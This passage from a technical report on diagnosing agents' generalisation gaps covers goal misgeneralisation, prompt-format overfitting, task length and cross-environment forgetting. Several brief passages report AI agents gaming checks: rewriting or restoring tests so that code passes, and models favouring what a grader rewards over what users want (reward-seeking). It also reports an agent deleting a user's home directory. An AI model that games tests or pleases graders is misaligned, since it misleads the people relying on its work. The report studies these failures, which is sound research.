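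The record was probably recent enough for that. Late in training, if a fifth of episodes used a random group and a fifth of those landed on carnivores, random choice alone would have supplied 100 carnivore outcomes every 2,500 episodes. MAGELLAN's memory of 5,000 episodes is also short compared with a run of 500,000. Suppose success on carnivores rose by 90 points over 50,000 episodes. Outcomes from the last 5,000 episodes would be 2,500 episodes old on average, so they would understate the agent's success by about 4 or 5 points, which can't explain an overestimate. Gaven and colleagues report that a few carnivore goals stayed unstable late in training. If the agent relapsed on one of those, old successes could have made the predictions too high, but a few goals are unlikely to account for a 30-point overestimate.

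The case is weaker for MAGELLAN, because it can make a separate prediction for each goal and its predictions could shift by any amount. Each of these hypothetical combinations produces the published error.

| Practised error | Generalisation gap | Prediction shift | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.30 |

In the top row, the competence model was accurate on practised goals but predicted none of the drop in the agent's performance on new ones. In the middle row, a third of the model's error was already present on practised goals. In the bottom row, the model predicted part of the drop, so its error understates how badly the agent generalised.

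The similar result for the expert groups doesn't show which row is right, because each estimator was scored on the agents it had helped to train. A 28-point gap in one set of agents is only indirect evidence about another set that practised different goals in a different order.

Averaging over the whole of training makes the two errors even harder to compare. Agents with expert groups learned fastest, so more of their tests came after they had begun to grow carnivores. In the earlier calculation, MAGELLAN's agents began to grow carnivores after 150,000 episodes, and its error averaged 0.43 from then on. If agents with expert groups began after 100,000 episodes, the corresponding average for them would be 0.35. The difference between the two errors would then be 8 points, compared with 2 points over the whole of training.

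The two estimators are also not independent, since both learned only from practised goals. Any two methods with that limitation would tend to err in the same direction, even if one could have learned the difference from better data.

The published errors are also unsigned, even though per-goal records underestimated their agents on grasping and MAGELLAN overestimated its agents on carnivores. If the researchers dropped the sign at each test and then averaged, some of the reported error is noise. With 64 episodes and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate is off by 5 points on average, so even a perfect competence model would appear to have an error of 0.05. At a true success rate of 98%, it would appear to have an error of 0.014. MAGELLAN's error of 0.01 on grasping is no larger than that, and much of its 0.05 on plants could also be noise. Its 0.30 on carnivores is too large to be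 explained this way, and with a standard error of about 0.06 across the eight training runs, it is also far too large to be chance variation between runs.

### Measurements that would settle it

Testing the final agents from the eight MAGELLAN runs and the eight runs with expert groups would settle most of this. The team could freeze each agent, run 10 episodes on each of 30 practised and 30 held-out carnivore goals, and record both estimators' predictions for every goal. (If there were only 25 practised carnivore goals, it could use them all.) That is 600 episodes per agent and 9,600 in all, less than 2% of the episodes in a single training run.

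Scoring both estimators on every agent would remove the main weakness of the published comparison. The team came close to this in the test that replaced all the goals during training. Romac explains that the expert groups tracked the same agent in parallel with MAGELLAN until the goals were replaced. At that point, both estimators had predictions for the agent on goals it had never practised. Comparing those predictions with the agent's success before it trained on the new goals would give a held-out error for each estimator, though for only one training run.

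If MAGELLAN's practised error and prediction shift were both near zero, its 30-point error would match the gap in its own agents, and the arithmetic would support the researchers' explanation. Retraining it on outcomes from half of the unseen carnivore goals would then show whether it could have predicted better. Its predictions draw on the whole scene, so its error on the other half might fall sharply, while the expert groups could only lower their prediction for every carnivore goal at once.

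The mix of goals also needs checking, because the agent had so few carnivore goals to practise. An object that appears in one carnivore goal in ten has a 7% chance of being absent from all 25 practised goals, and the game has many objects. Some of the unseen goals may therefore have required an animal or seed that the agent had never used in a carnivore goal.

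## Testing causes by changing the task

Once an investigator has confirmed that an agent does worse on held-out goals, reading the failed episodes usually suggests a few possible causes. The investigator can then test each one by changing a single feature of the task, such as its wording or length, and running the agent again.

### Reading the failed episodes

Agents with the same score can fail for different reasons. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) sorts 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files, and the model was a cause in 168 of them. In 76 of those, it pursued the wrong goal, such as rewriting a test to pass instead of fixing the code. In 38, it ignored an explicit instruction, and in 27 it used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, which that symbol also stands for. These reports cover only failures that somebody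 noticed, so the counts don't show how common each kind is.

Sometimes an agent doesn't follow an instruction because the software condensed a long session and left the instruction out. A better model wouldn't fix that, so an investigator should check whether the instruction was still in the agent's context when the agent went wrong.

Notes on each failed episode are also useful if they record the first action that couldn't have helped and the state in which the episode ended. Some successful episodes should be annotated the same way for comparison. If the agent repeats itself in half of its failures and half of its successes, repetition probably isn't why it fails.

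### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

An agent can fail at its assigned goal while skilfully pursuing a different one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation and contrasts it with capability failure, where the agent does nothing sensible in the new situation.

The best-known example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses the platform game CoinRun. The agent was a small neural network that learned to play from the screen image, not a language model. In every training level the coin was at the far right, so going for the coin and going to the right earned the same reward. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

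The success rate alone can hide this by suggesting partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59.1% of levels with randomly placed coins, close to the 55.5% baseline for getting it in passing. The agent's behaviour confirmed that it wasn't looking for the coin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests whether an agent has the wrong goal or lacks skill. The experimenter guesses which goal the agent is pursuing, then scores the agent on both that goal and the intended one. The test must include some levels where the two goals call for different behavior, such as levels with a coin in the middle, and some where they don't.

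| Diagnosis | Intended goal, levels where the goals coincide | Intended goal, levels where they differ | Suspected goal, levels where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | High | Low | High |
| Skill that doesn't carry over | High | Low | Low |
| Little skill anywhere | Low | Low | Low |

Some suspected goals are hard to score. In a maze game that rewarded agents only for opening chests, which required keys, agents learned to hoard keys. The experimenters therefore counted the keys each agent carried. The levels that separated the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests had at most three reachable chests, so a fourth key was useless.

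When there are several suspects, Bayes' rule can weigh them. Langosco and colleagues write the probability of a candidate goal R, given a recorded episode τ, as

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

Suppose an agent's goal is equally likely to be the coin or the right-hand end, and that the agent would run past a reachable coin 5% of the time if its goal were the coin and 80% of the time if its goal were the right-hand end. After one episode in which it runs past the coin, the probability that its goal is the right-hand end is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. The formal definition in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also requires that pursuing some goal explains the agent's actions better than following an aimless routine does. An agent stuck in a loop would probably not meet that condition.

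In Little-Zoo, an episode with a carnivore goal might end with a grown cow and an unfed lion. The agent may have been pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have run out of steps. Raising the step limit would help distinguish these causes, because an agent that had only run out of steps would go on to feed the lion.

The CoinRun failure depended on how consistently the coin was at the right in training levels. Putting it in a random place in 2% of those levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere.

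### Wrong goals in language-model agents

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports a related failure in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The experimenters replaced the agent's task in ALFWorld, the household simulation, and checked whether the model still chose the action that suited the old task. In one case, the model correctly stated that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in the drawer, as the old task required.

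Training made this worse, since later versions of the agent kept the old action more often than earlier ones did. The problem persisted after training on three environments at once, and after training on examples in which GPT-5.4 restated the task before choosing an action.

This failure may differ from the one in CoinRun. The agent could be pursuing the old goal, or it could have a habit of putting phones in drawers. To tell which, an investigator could let the episode continue and score whether the agent completes the old task.

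The cellphone case also shows that an agent can state the right goal but act on a different one. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of agents that manage an investment portfolio, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify the goals that agents stated at the end of a run. When an agent's instructions had switched between goals during the run and its stated goal had drifted, it nearly always described a mixture, such as a portfolio with both high profits and low emissions. Evaluators can use stated goals to help decide which goal to score, but they should base the score on the agent's actions.

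Familiar objects can also distract an agent from its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always reached the goal when it needed a key to open a door on the way. It did slightly worse in a simpler version with a key but no door, possibly because the model had learned in training that keys usually mean progress in games.

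After reinforcement learning, pleasing the grader is always a possible motive, because on practised goals it earns the same reward as doing the task. If a model adopts a coding style after learning that its grader rewards it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates these possibilities by teaching the model that the grader rewards one thing and the user wants another. In tests on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, later versions favoured what the grader rewards more than earlier ones did.

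### Wording and format

If the failed episodes don't point to a wrong goal, the investigator can change the task. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of episodes with practised goals and 60% with held-out ones, and the held-out instructions use unfamiliar wording. Rewriting them in the familiar wording raises success to 80%, so wording accounts for 20 of the 35 points. The investigator should also put the practised goals into the unfamiliar wording. If success on them falls to about 75%, the wording has a similar effect on both sets of goals. If success hardly changes, the wording matters only in combination with something else new in the held-out tasks.

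*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) changed the wording and format of planning problems. The model, Qwen-3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters), read a formal description of a domain, such as stacking blocks or running a ferry, along with a starting situation and a goal. It then wrote a complete plan without any feedback, so it was not an agent in the sense used here. An automatic checker tested whether each action was possible and whether the plan reached the goal.

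The researchers generated 40,000 examples from 10 domains and trained on 80% of them, keeping the rest for validation. After three passes through the training data, the model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two new domains.

They then trained three other versions of the model:

- **Renamed symbols.** Arbitrary labels such as a_0 and o_7 replaced the names of actions, objects and properties. The labels changed from one problem to the next, so the model couldn't learn what any of them meant.
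- **Shortened plans.** The plans lost their time stamps, brackets and end marker but kept the same actions.
- **Reward from the checker.** This version began as a partly trained copy of the shortened-plan model and continued with GRPO. A valid plan that reached the goal earned 1, a plan that ran but missed the goal earned 0.1, an impossible action cost 0.1, and a plan with faulty syntax earned nothing.

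| Version | Ten familiar domains | Blocksworld only | Maintenance only | Two new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 90% | 98% | 0% |
| Renamed symbols | 71.4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened plans | 72.2% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Reward from the checker | 78.1% | 92% | 98% | 0% |

Belcamino and colleagues conclude that the model depends heavily on surface form. However, most of the drop from renaming the symbols comes from Maintenance, and most of the drop from shortening the plans comes from Blocksworld. When those domains are excluded, renaming lowers the average only from 81.2% to 79.3%, and shortening lowers it from 82.1% to 79.8%. Blocksworld was unstable even in the original version, which scored 96%, 50% and 90% after one, two and three passes. Each version had only one training run, so the Blocksworld collapse with shortened plans may be partly due to chance.

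The models with renamed symbols and shortened plans were trained and tested in those formats, so their lower scores suggest that the formats are harder to learn from, not that the original model relied on familiar names. Testing whether it did would require giving the original model familiar problems with renamed symbols, without further training.

We can't tell from the zeros on the new domains whether any change helped a little. A score that gave credit for reaching part of the goal might have shown some progress. The failed plans had correct syntax, and impossible actions were fairly rare, but the plans looped or wandered without approaching the goal. This looks more like a failure of capability than pursuit of a wrong goal.

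The 83-point difference may also overstate the failure to generalise, because some domains are hard even for a model trained on them. The original model solved only 16% of problems in the Satellite domain after training on it. Training a model on the two new domains would show how hard they are.

Changing the format only at test time gives a cleaner result. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) trained agents in a text version of BabyAI and on household tasks. It presented the same information in four formats: separate lines, the same lines in a different order, tagged sections and ordinary prose.

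In the household tasks, two Flan-T5 models with 78 million and 780 million parameters succeeded more than 90% of the time with the prompt format they were trained on. Changing the prompt from separate lines to prose lowered success by more than 30%, and switching to tagged sections had a similar effect in BabyAI. The goals were unchanged, so the format must have caused the drop. Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting, and they found the same trend in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

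The models' internal representations may explain this. Aissi and colleagues measured how similar these were on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. Different situations in the same format scored at least 0.99, while the same situation in different formats scored 0.38 to 0.54. The figures were almost the same before reinforcement learning, so training neither created this pattern nor removed it.

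Training on all four formats made success rates more even across formats but lowered the highest rate. A better remedy was to train on one format and add a penalty for representing the same situation differently in different formats. On a fifth format that neither remedy had used, the smallest model succeeded 92% of the time with the penalty, compared with 77% after ordinary training on four formats. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 76% and 66%.

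These models are very small by 2026 standards. Rabanser and colleagues' tests on newer models found that rewording harmed some of them much more than others, so an investigator needs to run this test on the specific agent being studied. The test is easy to set up because it requires only practised goals in a new format.

### BabyAI's list of valid actions

An environment's interface can also affect how well skills carry over. Xi and colleagues suspected that their BabyAI agent did badly on WebShop because it had come to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI prints at every step. Two students tested this in a project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course.

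The students trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on BabyAI twice, with the same data and settings. One version was shown the list at every step, and the other was shown only fixed examples of how to write an action. They then tested both versions in BabyAI, with and without the list, and in ALFWorld, which neither had been trained on. They also added a list like BabyAI's to ALFWorld.

| Version | BabyAI with list | BabyAI without list | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with list added |
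|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.273 | 0.188 | 0.013 | – |
| Trained with list | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Trained without list | 0.323 | 0.281 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Removing the list from BabyAI lowered the score by about 5 points for the agent trained with it, 4 points for the agent trained without it, and 9 points for the untrained model. Training with the list therefore didn't make the agent noticeably more dependent on it. Adding the list to ALFWorld didn't help.

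The students concluded that the interface wasn't the cause. Based on the failed episodes, they suggested that the agent had learned from BabyAI to act on the nearest plausible object. In one ALFWorld task that required heating an apple, the agent went to the fridge, found no apple, picked up a potato and then got stuck trying to heat and cool it.

This is a course report with one training run per version, and its design can't rule out Xi and colleagues' explanation. They were explaining a drop in performance, but an agent that starts at 0.013 on 80 ALFWorld games, which is a single success, can hardly get worse. The large loss Xi and colleagues saw was on WebShop, with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the same agent gained slightly on ALFWorld.

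The students' agents also improved less on BabyAI, by 5 points compared with 22 for Xi and colleagues' larger model, so they may not have had enough training to become dependent on anything. A better test would be to train the 7-billion-parameter model with and without the list and try both versions on WebShop.

### Longer tasks

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (ICLR 2026), Tong, Ye and colleagues tested the effect of new places separately from the effect of longer tasks. They trained small eight-layer language models from scratch to find shortest paths on grid maps. Each model received only the start and end points and had to write the whole path as compass directions without reasoning first.

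In an earlier stage of training, the model had learned the layout of every map, including the test maps, from random walks. It then practised finding shortest paths of at most 20 steps, on one map only. On other maps, it found more than 90% of shortest paths of that length or less. On longer paths its success rate fell sharply, even on the map it had practised on.

A model could fail on a long path because there are more places to go wrong, or because it can solve each part but not the whole. To tell these explanations apart, Tong and colleagues split each long path into two parts of at most 20 steps and tested the model on the parts as well as the whole path.

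| | Paths of 21–30 steps | Paths of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path solved | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts solved separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path solved, when both parts were | 81.1% | 58.9% |
| Whole path solved although a part was not (share of all paths) | 8.2% | 6.1% |

The success rate on whole paths is the second row times the third, plus the fourth. For the longer group, that is 0.796 × 0.589 + 0.061, or 53%. If the third row had stayed at 81.1%, the model would have solved about 71% of the longer paths. So of the 24-point drop between the groups, about 7 points come from the parts being harder and from a drop in the fourth row. The other 18 or so come from the model failing more often to produce the whole path even when it could solve both parts.

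Drawing ten answers and keeping the shortest improved the results but didn't stop the decline. Training on slightly longer paths helped much more. Adding paths of 32 and 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step paths to nearly 90%. Adding paths of 22 and 24 steps helped only a little, and adding paths of 80 steps made the results worse.

These small models had no chance to reason or check their progress. A frontier agent can do both, so its success rate may fall much more slowly as tasks get longer.

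### How small errors add up

Longer tasks can also turn a small difference in per-step reliability into a large gap in success rates. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability r, independently of the other steps, and can't undo a mistake. It then completes a task of n steps with probability r<sup>n</sup>. If r is the same for practised and held-out goals of equal length, extra steps lower both success rates equally and there is no gap. The table shows the effect of length when r is 0.99 on practised goals and 0.95 on held-out ones.

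| Steps | Success, practised | Success, held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 8 points |
| 4 | 96% | 81% | 15 points |
| 7 | 93% | 70% | 23 points |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 31 points |
| 40 | 67% | 13% | 54 points |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 36 points |

A gap of 4 percentage points in the success rate per step grows to 31 points over 10 steps. The gap is widest at about 40 steps and then narrows, because the agent increasingly fails on practised goals too.

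Longer tasks fail more often, so the investigator should compare practised and held-out goals of equal length. If the success rate per step, r, is 0.95 throughout, an agent that practised two-step goals and was tested on ten-step ones would show a 30-point gap from length alone.

The first four lengths in the table are those of the shortest solutions in Little-Zoo. If a constant difference per step explained the competence model's 30-point error on carnivores, the error on herbivores should have been about 23 points, but it was 8. These are prediction errors averaged over training, not generalisation gaps, so this is only a rough check. It suggests that something besides length made carnivore goals difficult, such as how few of them the agent could practise.

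The same formula gives an agent's average reliability per step, which is p<sup>1/n</sup> if the agent completes a share p of its n-step tasks. If errors simply add up, this reliability should be the same for short and long tasks. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, it fell as the whole path got longer. With n set to the midpoint of each length group, the error rate per step was about 0.6% on the separate parts, 1.0% on paths of 21 to 30 steps and 1.8% on paths of 31 to 40.

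Starting an episode partway through can show where the errors occur. An investigator could begin a ten-step carnivore goal with the herbivore already grown, leaving only the last three steps. With the reliabilities in the table, success would be 97% on practised goals and 86% on held-out ones, a gap of 11 points instead of 31. If the gap stays near 31 points, the extra errors on held-out goals occur in the last three steps, such as bringing the food to the lion, and if the gap disappears, they occur earlier.

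The formula ignores that agents in many real environments can notice and correct their mistakes. An agent that corrects most of its mistakes can complete long tasks despite frequent errors, and it may do worse on held-out goals because it corrects fewer mistakes there. To test this, the investigator can introduce the same harmless mistake, such as putting an object in the wrong place, into practised and held-out episodes and compare how often the agent recovers.

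## Testing causes by changing the training

Changing the task shows which task features make an agent fail, but not how training led to the failure. The agent may have practised too few goals, or goals that were too alike. It may once have been able to reach the held-out goals but lost that ability while learning something else. Or it may still have the ability but not use it under ordinary test conditions. An agent that never learned a skill needs broader practice, but one that has the skill and doesn't use it may need only a better prompt.

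A first test that takes little compute is to run the starting model (the agent before training) on the held-out goals. Suppose the trained agent succeeds in 60% of episodes on these goals. If the starting model succeeded in 75%, training destroyed some ability or made the agent stop using it. If it succeeded in 20%, practice carried over, but only partly. If it also succeeded in 60%, practice may have had no effect, or gains on some goals may have cancelled losses on others. Comparing the two versions goal by goal can show which happened.

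### Losses in unpractised environments

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* reports this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained the model with GRPO in one of four environments (ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban or SciWorld, the simulated science laboratory) and tested it in the other three. They repeated each run with three random seeds and averaged the results of the last four saved versions.

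The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its success rate there could hardly fall. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models, A and B. Model A had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its success rate there from near zero to 34.4%. In SciWorld, success stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. For model B, they used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example episodes. The examples were expert demonstrations from SciWorld and model A's episodes from ALFWorld and WebShop.

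The table gives success rates in percent, with practised environments in italics.

| Starting model | Then trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| A | ALFWorld | *73.0* | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| A | WebShop | 10.8 | *58.0* | 12.8 | – |
| A | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | *48.5* | – |
| B | – | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| B | ALFWorld | *82.5* | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
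| B | WebShop | 17.0 | *67.0* | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| B | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | *49.8* | 13.0 |
| B | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | *38.2* |

Every agent improved where it trained, but success in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 cases. The paper's tables give different figures for WebShop after training in ALFWorld. One table has 15.2 for model A and 30.5 for model B, while another has 10.8 and 17.8, but both show a decline.

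Losses like these widen the generalisation gap. Before training, Model A scored 8.6 points higher in WebShop than in ALFWorld. After training in ALFWorld, it scored 57.8 points higher in ALFWorld than in WebShop. Of that 66.4-point change, 47.2 points came from improvement in ALFWorld and 19.2 from the decline in WebShop. Someone who tested only the final agent would see the 57.8-point gap but not the decline in WebShop.

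### What the least harmful environments had in common

Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered model B's success rate on SciWorld's laboratory tasks from 18.0% to 13.0%. Training instead in ALFWorld, a realistic household simulation, lowered it to 10.0%.

To compare the training environments overall, the researchers ranked the agents within each test environment and added up the ranks. They then looked for properties that might explain the order. The table shows the two properties they chose, using the ranking for model B.

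| Trained in | Rank | Characters per observation | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 1 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 2 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 4 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The researchers suggest that long observations force an agent to pick out what matters and long episodes force it to plan. But ordering the four environments by either property does not reproduce the ranking. With so few environments, an unrelated property would have a 38% chance of matching the ranking at least as well as observation length does, and a 21% chance of matching it at least as well as episode length does. The paper calls this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

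Episode length is also a doubtful measure of planning. The researchers counted every failed attempt as 50 steps, so the measure mostly reflects how often the model failed. If model B failed 86% of its Sokoban attempts, as its success rate suggests, those failures account for 43 of the 44 steps in its average.

Another possible explanation is that agents forget more when they learn more. Model B gained 61 points in ALFWorld but only 36 in Sokoban. To test this explanation, the researchers doubled the Sokoban training, which raised the gain to 68 points, slightly more than the gain in ALFWorld. The agent still succeeded in 36.9% of WebShop episodes, more than the agent trained in ALFWorld. In SciWorld, however, it lost its advantage, as its success rate fell to 9.7%, about the same as the other agent's 10.0%.

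### Adding irrelevant text

Observations are easy to lengthen, so the researchers could test that property directly. In about half of the training episodes, they added random sentences unrelated to the goal, such as a mention of a cracked bowl in ALFWorld, an advertisement for pyjamas in WebShop or a note about rubble beyond the wall in Sokoban. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. The table shows success rates without and with the added text.

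| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ALFWorld | – | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – |
| A | WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.8 → 11.0 | – |
| A | Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – |
| B | ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| B | WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
| B | Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 |

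Success rose in 11 of 15 cases, and the average gain across all 15 was 2.8 points. Success in the practised environments changed by at most 4 points. For model A, the paper reports relative improvements of 33%, 36% and 43%, but the improvements calculated from the success rates in the table are 20%, 22% and 30%.

The added text mostly limited the damage. In 14 of the 15 cases, the agent still did worse than its starting model. Too little text had no visible effect, and too much made the training tasks hard to learn.

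This is better evidence of a cause than the ranking is, because the researchers changed only the observations. But random sentences make observations more varied as well as longer. Adding the same passage to every episode would show whether length alone helps.

### Imitation before training and reasoning during it

Supervised training seems to have protected the skills it covered. After training in Sokoban, model A's success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. Model B had supervised training on WebShop examples, and its rate fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%, even though those examples were unfiltered episodes from a model that usually failed.

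The pattern reversed in Sokoban, which the examples didn't include. Training in ALFWorld or WebShop lowered model B's success rate in Sokoban by 4 to 5 points, while model A's rose slightly. The researchers conclude that supervised training consolidates the skills it covers and makes others easier to lose. Since they compared only one model of each kind, the idea needs testing with other sets of examples.

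The researchers also trained and tested agents that had to act without first writing out their reasoning. In the environment they had trained in, these agents often did as well as agents that reasoned first, or better. In ALFWorld, for example, model A had a success rate of 77.0% without reasoning and 73.0% with it. But when the agents trained in ALFWorld were tested in WebShop, those without reasoning succeeded on only 0.8% of tasks for model A and 1.0% for model B, compared with 15.2% and 30.5% for those with reasoning.

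Most other comparisons also favoured reasoning, though there were exceptions. After training in WebShop, for example, both models did better in Sokoban without it. (The paper summarises some of these effects as falls of more than 200%, which is impossible for a success rate.)

The researchers suggest that reasoning keeps an agent from relying on shortcuts that work only in one environment. But reasoning could also help during the test itself, whatever the agent learned in training. Training an agent with reasoning and turning the reasoning off only for the test would separate these effects.

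### Why another study found small gains

Xi and colleagues found small average gains in new environments, whereas this study found mostly losses. The results differ less than these averages do on WebShop and ALFWorld, the only environments used in both studies. Training in WebShop lowered performance in ALFWorld in both. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger model by 5.7 points, but in this study it lowered WebShop success by 19 points for model A and 8 for model B.

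The starting models may explain much of this. Model A had acquired its WebShop skill in 20 training steps just before the experiment, and a skill learned so recently may be easy to lose. Xi and colleagues' models could already earn some reward in WebShop before training on it. After they had trained in an environment until they stopped improving, they also forgot little of it. Thorough practice may make a skill harder to lose, but neither study tested that.

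The studies also used different base models, Llama in one and Qwen2.5 in the other, and scored WebShop differently, with Xi and colleagues giving partial credit. Prompts are another possible cause. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, the prompts for all four environments list the available actions, while Xi and colleagues suspected that their agent did worse in WebShop because it had come to depend on the list of actions in BabyAI.

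Both studies show that training in one environment can improve or worsen performance in another. We can still only guess which difference between the studies reversed the average. Someone could test the most likely ones by training each base model in WebShop twice, once for 20 steps and once until it stops improving, and then training all four resulting agents in ALFWorld with the same prompts and scoring.

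### Office tasks that improved coding

Training on a broader range of tasks can improve larger models even on kinds of work they didn't train for. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained the 122-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks in 27 categories. The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web browsing, but no software engineering. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 turns.

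The starting model rarely solved these tasks even with four attempts, so reinforcement learning alone would have had few successes to reinforce. The team first trained the model to imitate 3,000 high-scoring episodes by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved in one attempt. τ²-Bench is a later version of τ-bench.

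| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

SWE-bench Pro is the most informative of these, because Toolathlon shares some tools with the training tasks. Chance differences between tasks would rarely produce a gain of 5.8 points on SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks. But Mehta and colleagues trained only one agent, so they can't tell how much the gain would vary if they repeated the training. They also can't tell how much of the gain came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning.

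After training, the agent also ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts at coding tasks, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. In one task, a test still checked for the behaviour that the agent had to change. The starting model restored the old behaviour to pass the test, while the trained agent identified the test as outdated.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) argue in a companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, that office work and software engineering require the same habits. In both, the agent has to choose sensible subgoals, keep track of the situation, remember the overall requirements and check its results. They hypothesize that variety helps because a shortcut that works with one spreadsheet tool is useful in only a few of the 363 tasks, while checking the result is useful in most.

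Part of the improvement may have a simpler cause. During reinforcement learning, an unsuccessful attempt could still earn a reward of up to 0.40 for calling tools, using more than three different ones and finishing normally. The agent may have learned to keep trying and to submit something a grader could score. Mehta and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't run a version without that reward. The reward would not directly explain the extra testing of code, which wasn't one of its criteria.

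When the team trained the agent on the same 363 tasks a second and third time, its actions became less varied and its performance eventually fell. This suggests that the agent needed more kinds of task, although repeating the old ones doesn't test whether new ones would have helped.

An investigator can test whether the breadth of training matters by changing the number of different goals while keeping the number of episodes fixed. Little-Zoo would suit this test because its agents had so few carnivore goals to practise. One group of agents could attempt 25 carnivore goals 400 times each, and another could attempt 500 goals 20 times each, so that both groups train for 10,000 episodes. Both would then attempt the same held-out goals. If the second group did better, variety would be the cause. If both did equally badly, the investigator could double the number of episodes to see whether the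 agents needed more practice.

### What varied training reinforces

The mathematics of GRPO suggests why varied practice might favour general habits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an approximate rule for how fast a behaviour spreads during training:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here Δθ is the change in the behaviour's log-weight after one batch of attempts, which determines how common the behaviour becomes. The share of attempts that show the behaviour is π, and Ā is their average advantage, or how much better they score than other attempts at the same task. The constant κη depends on the training method.

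Suppose an agent trains equally in ten environments. It checks its results in 10% of attempts in every environment, and it uses a trick in 10% of attempts in the one environment where the trick works. Over the whole batch, π is 10% for checking and 1% for the trick. If both have the same advantage, checking gets ten times the push. If the agent trained only in the environment with the trick, both would get the same push.

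The Beam report applied its rule to safety-relevant behaviours, not to success on held-out tasks, so using it here is an extrapolation. The rule also implies that training does not reinforce a useful behaviour that never appears in training attempts, however varied the tasks are.

Like useful habits, seeking reward for its own sake can work in any task that has a grader. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Testing such arguments on real models requires measurements, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures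 that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

If broader training raises success on held-out goals, the agent may only have become better at working out what a grader will accept. Coding tasks with a faulty test would help reveal this, because passing the test then requires different actions from doing the task correctly.

### Tests for unused ability

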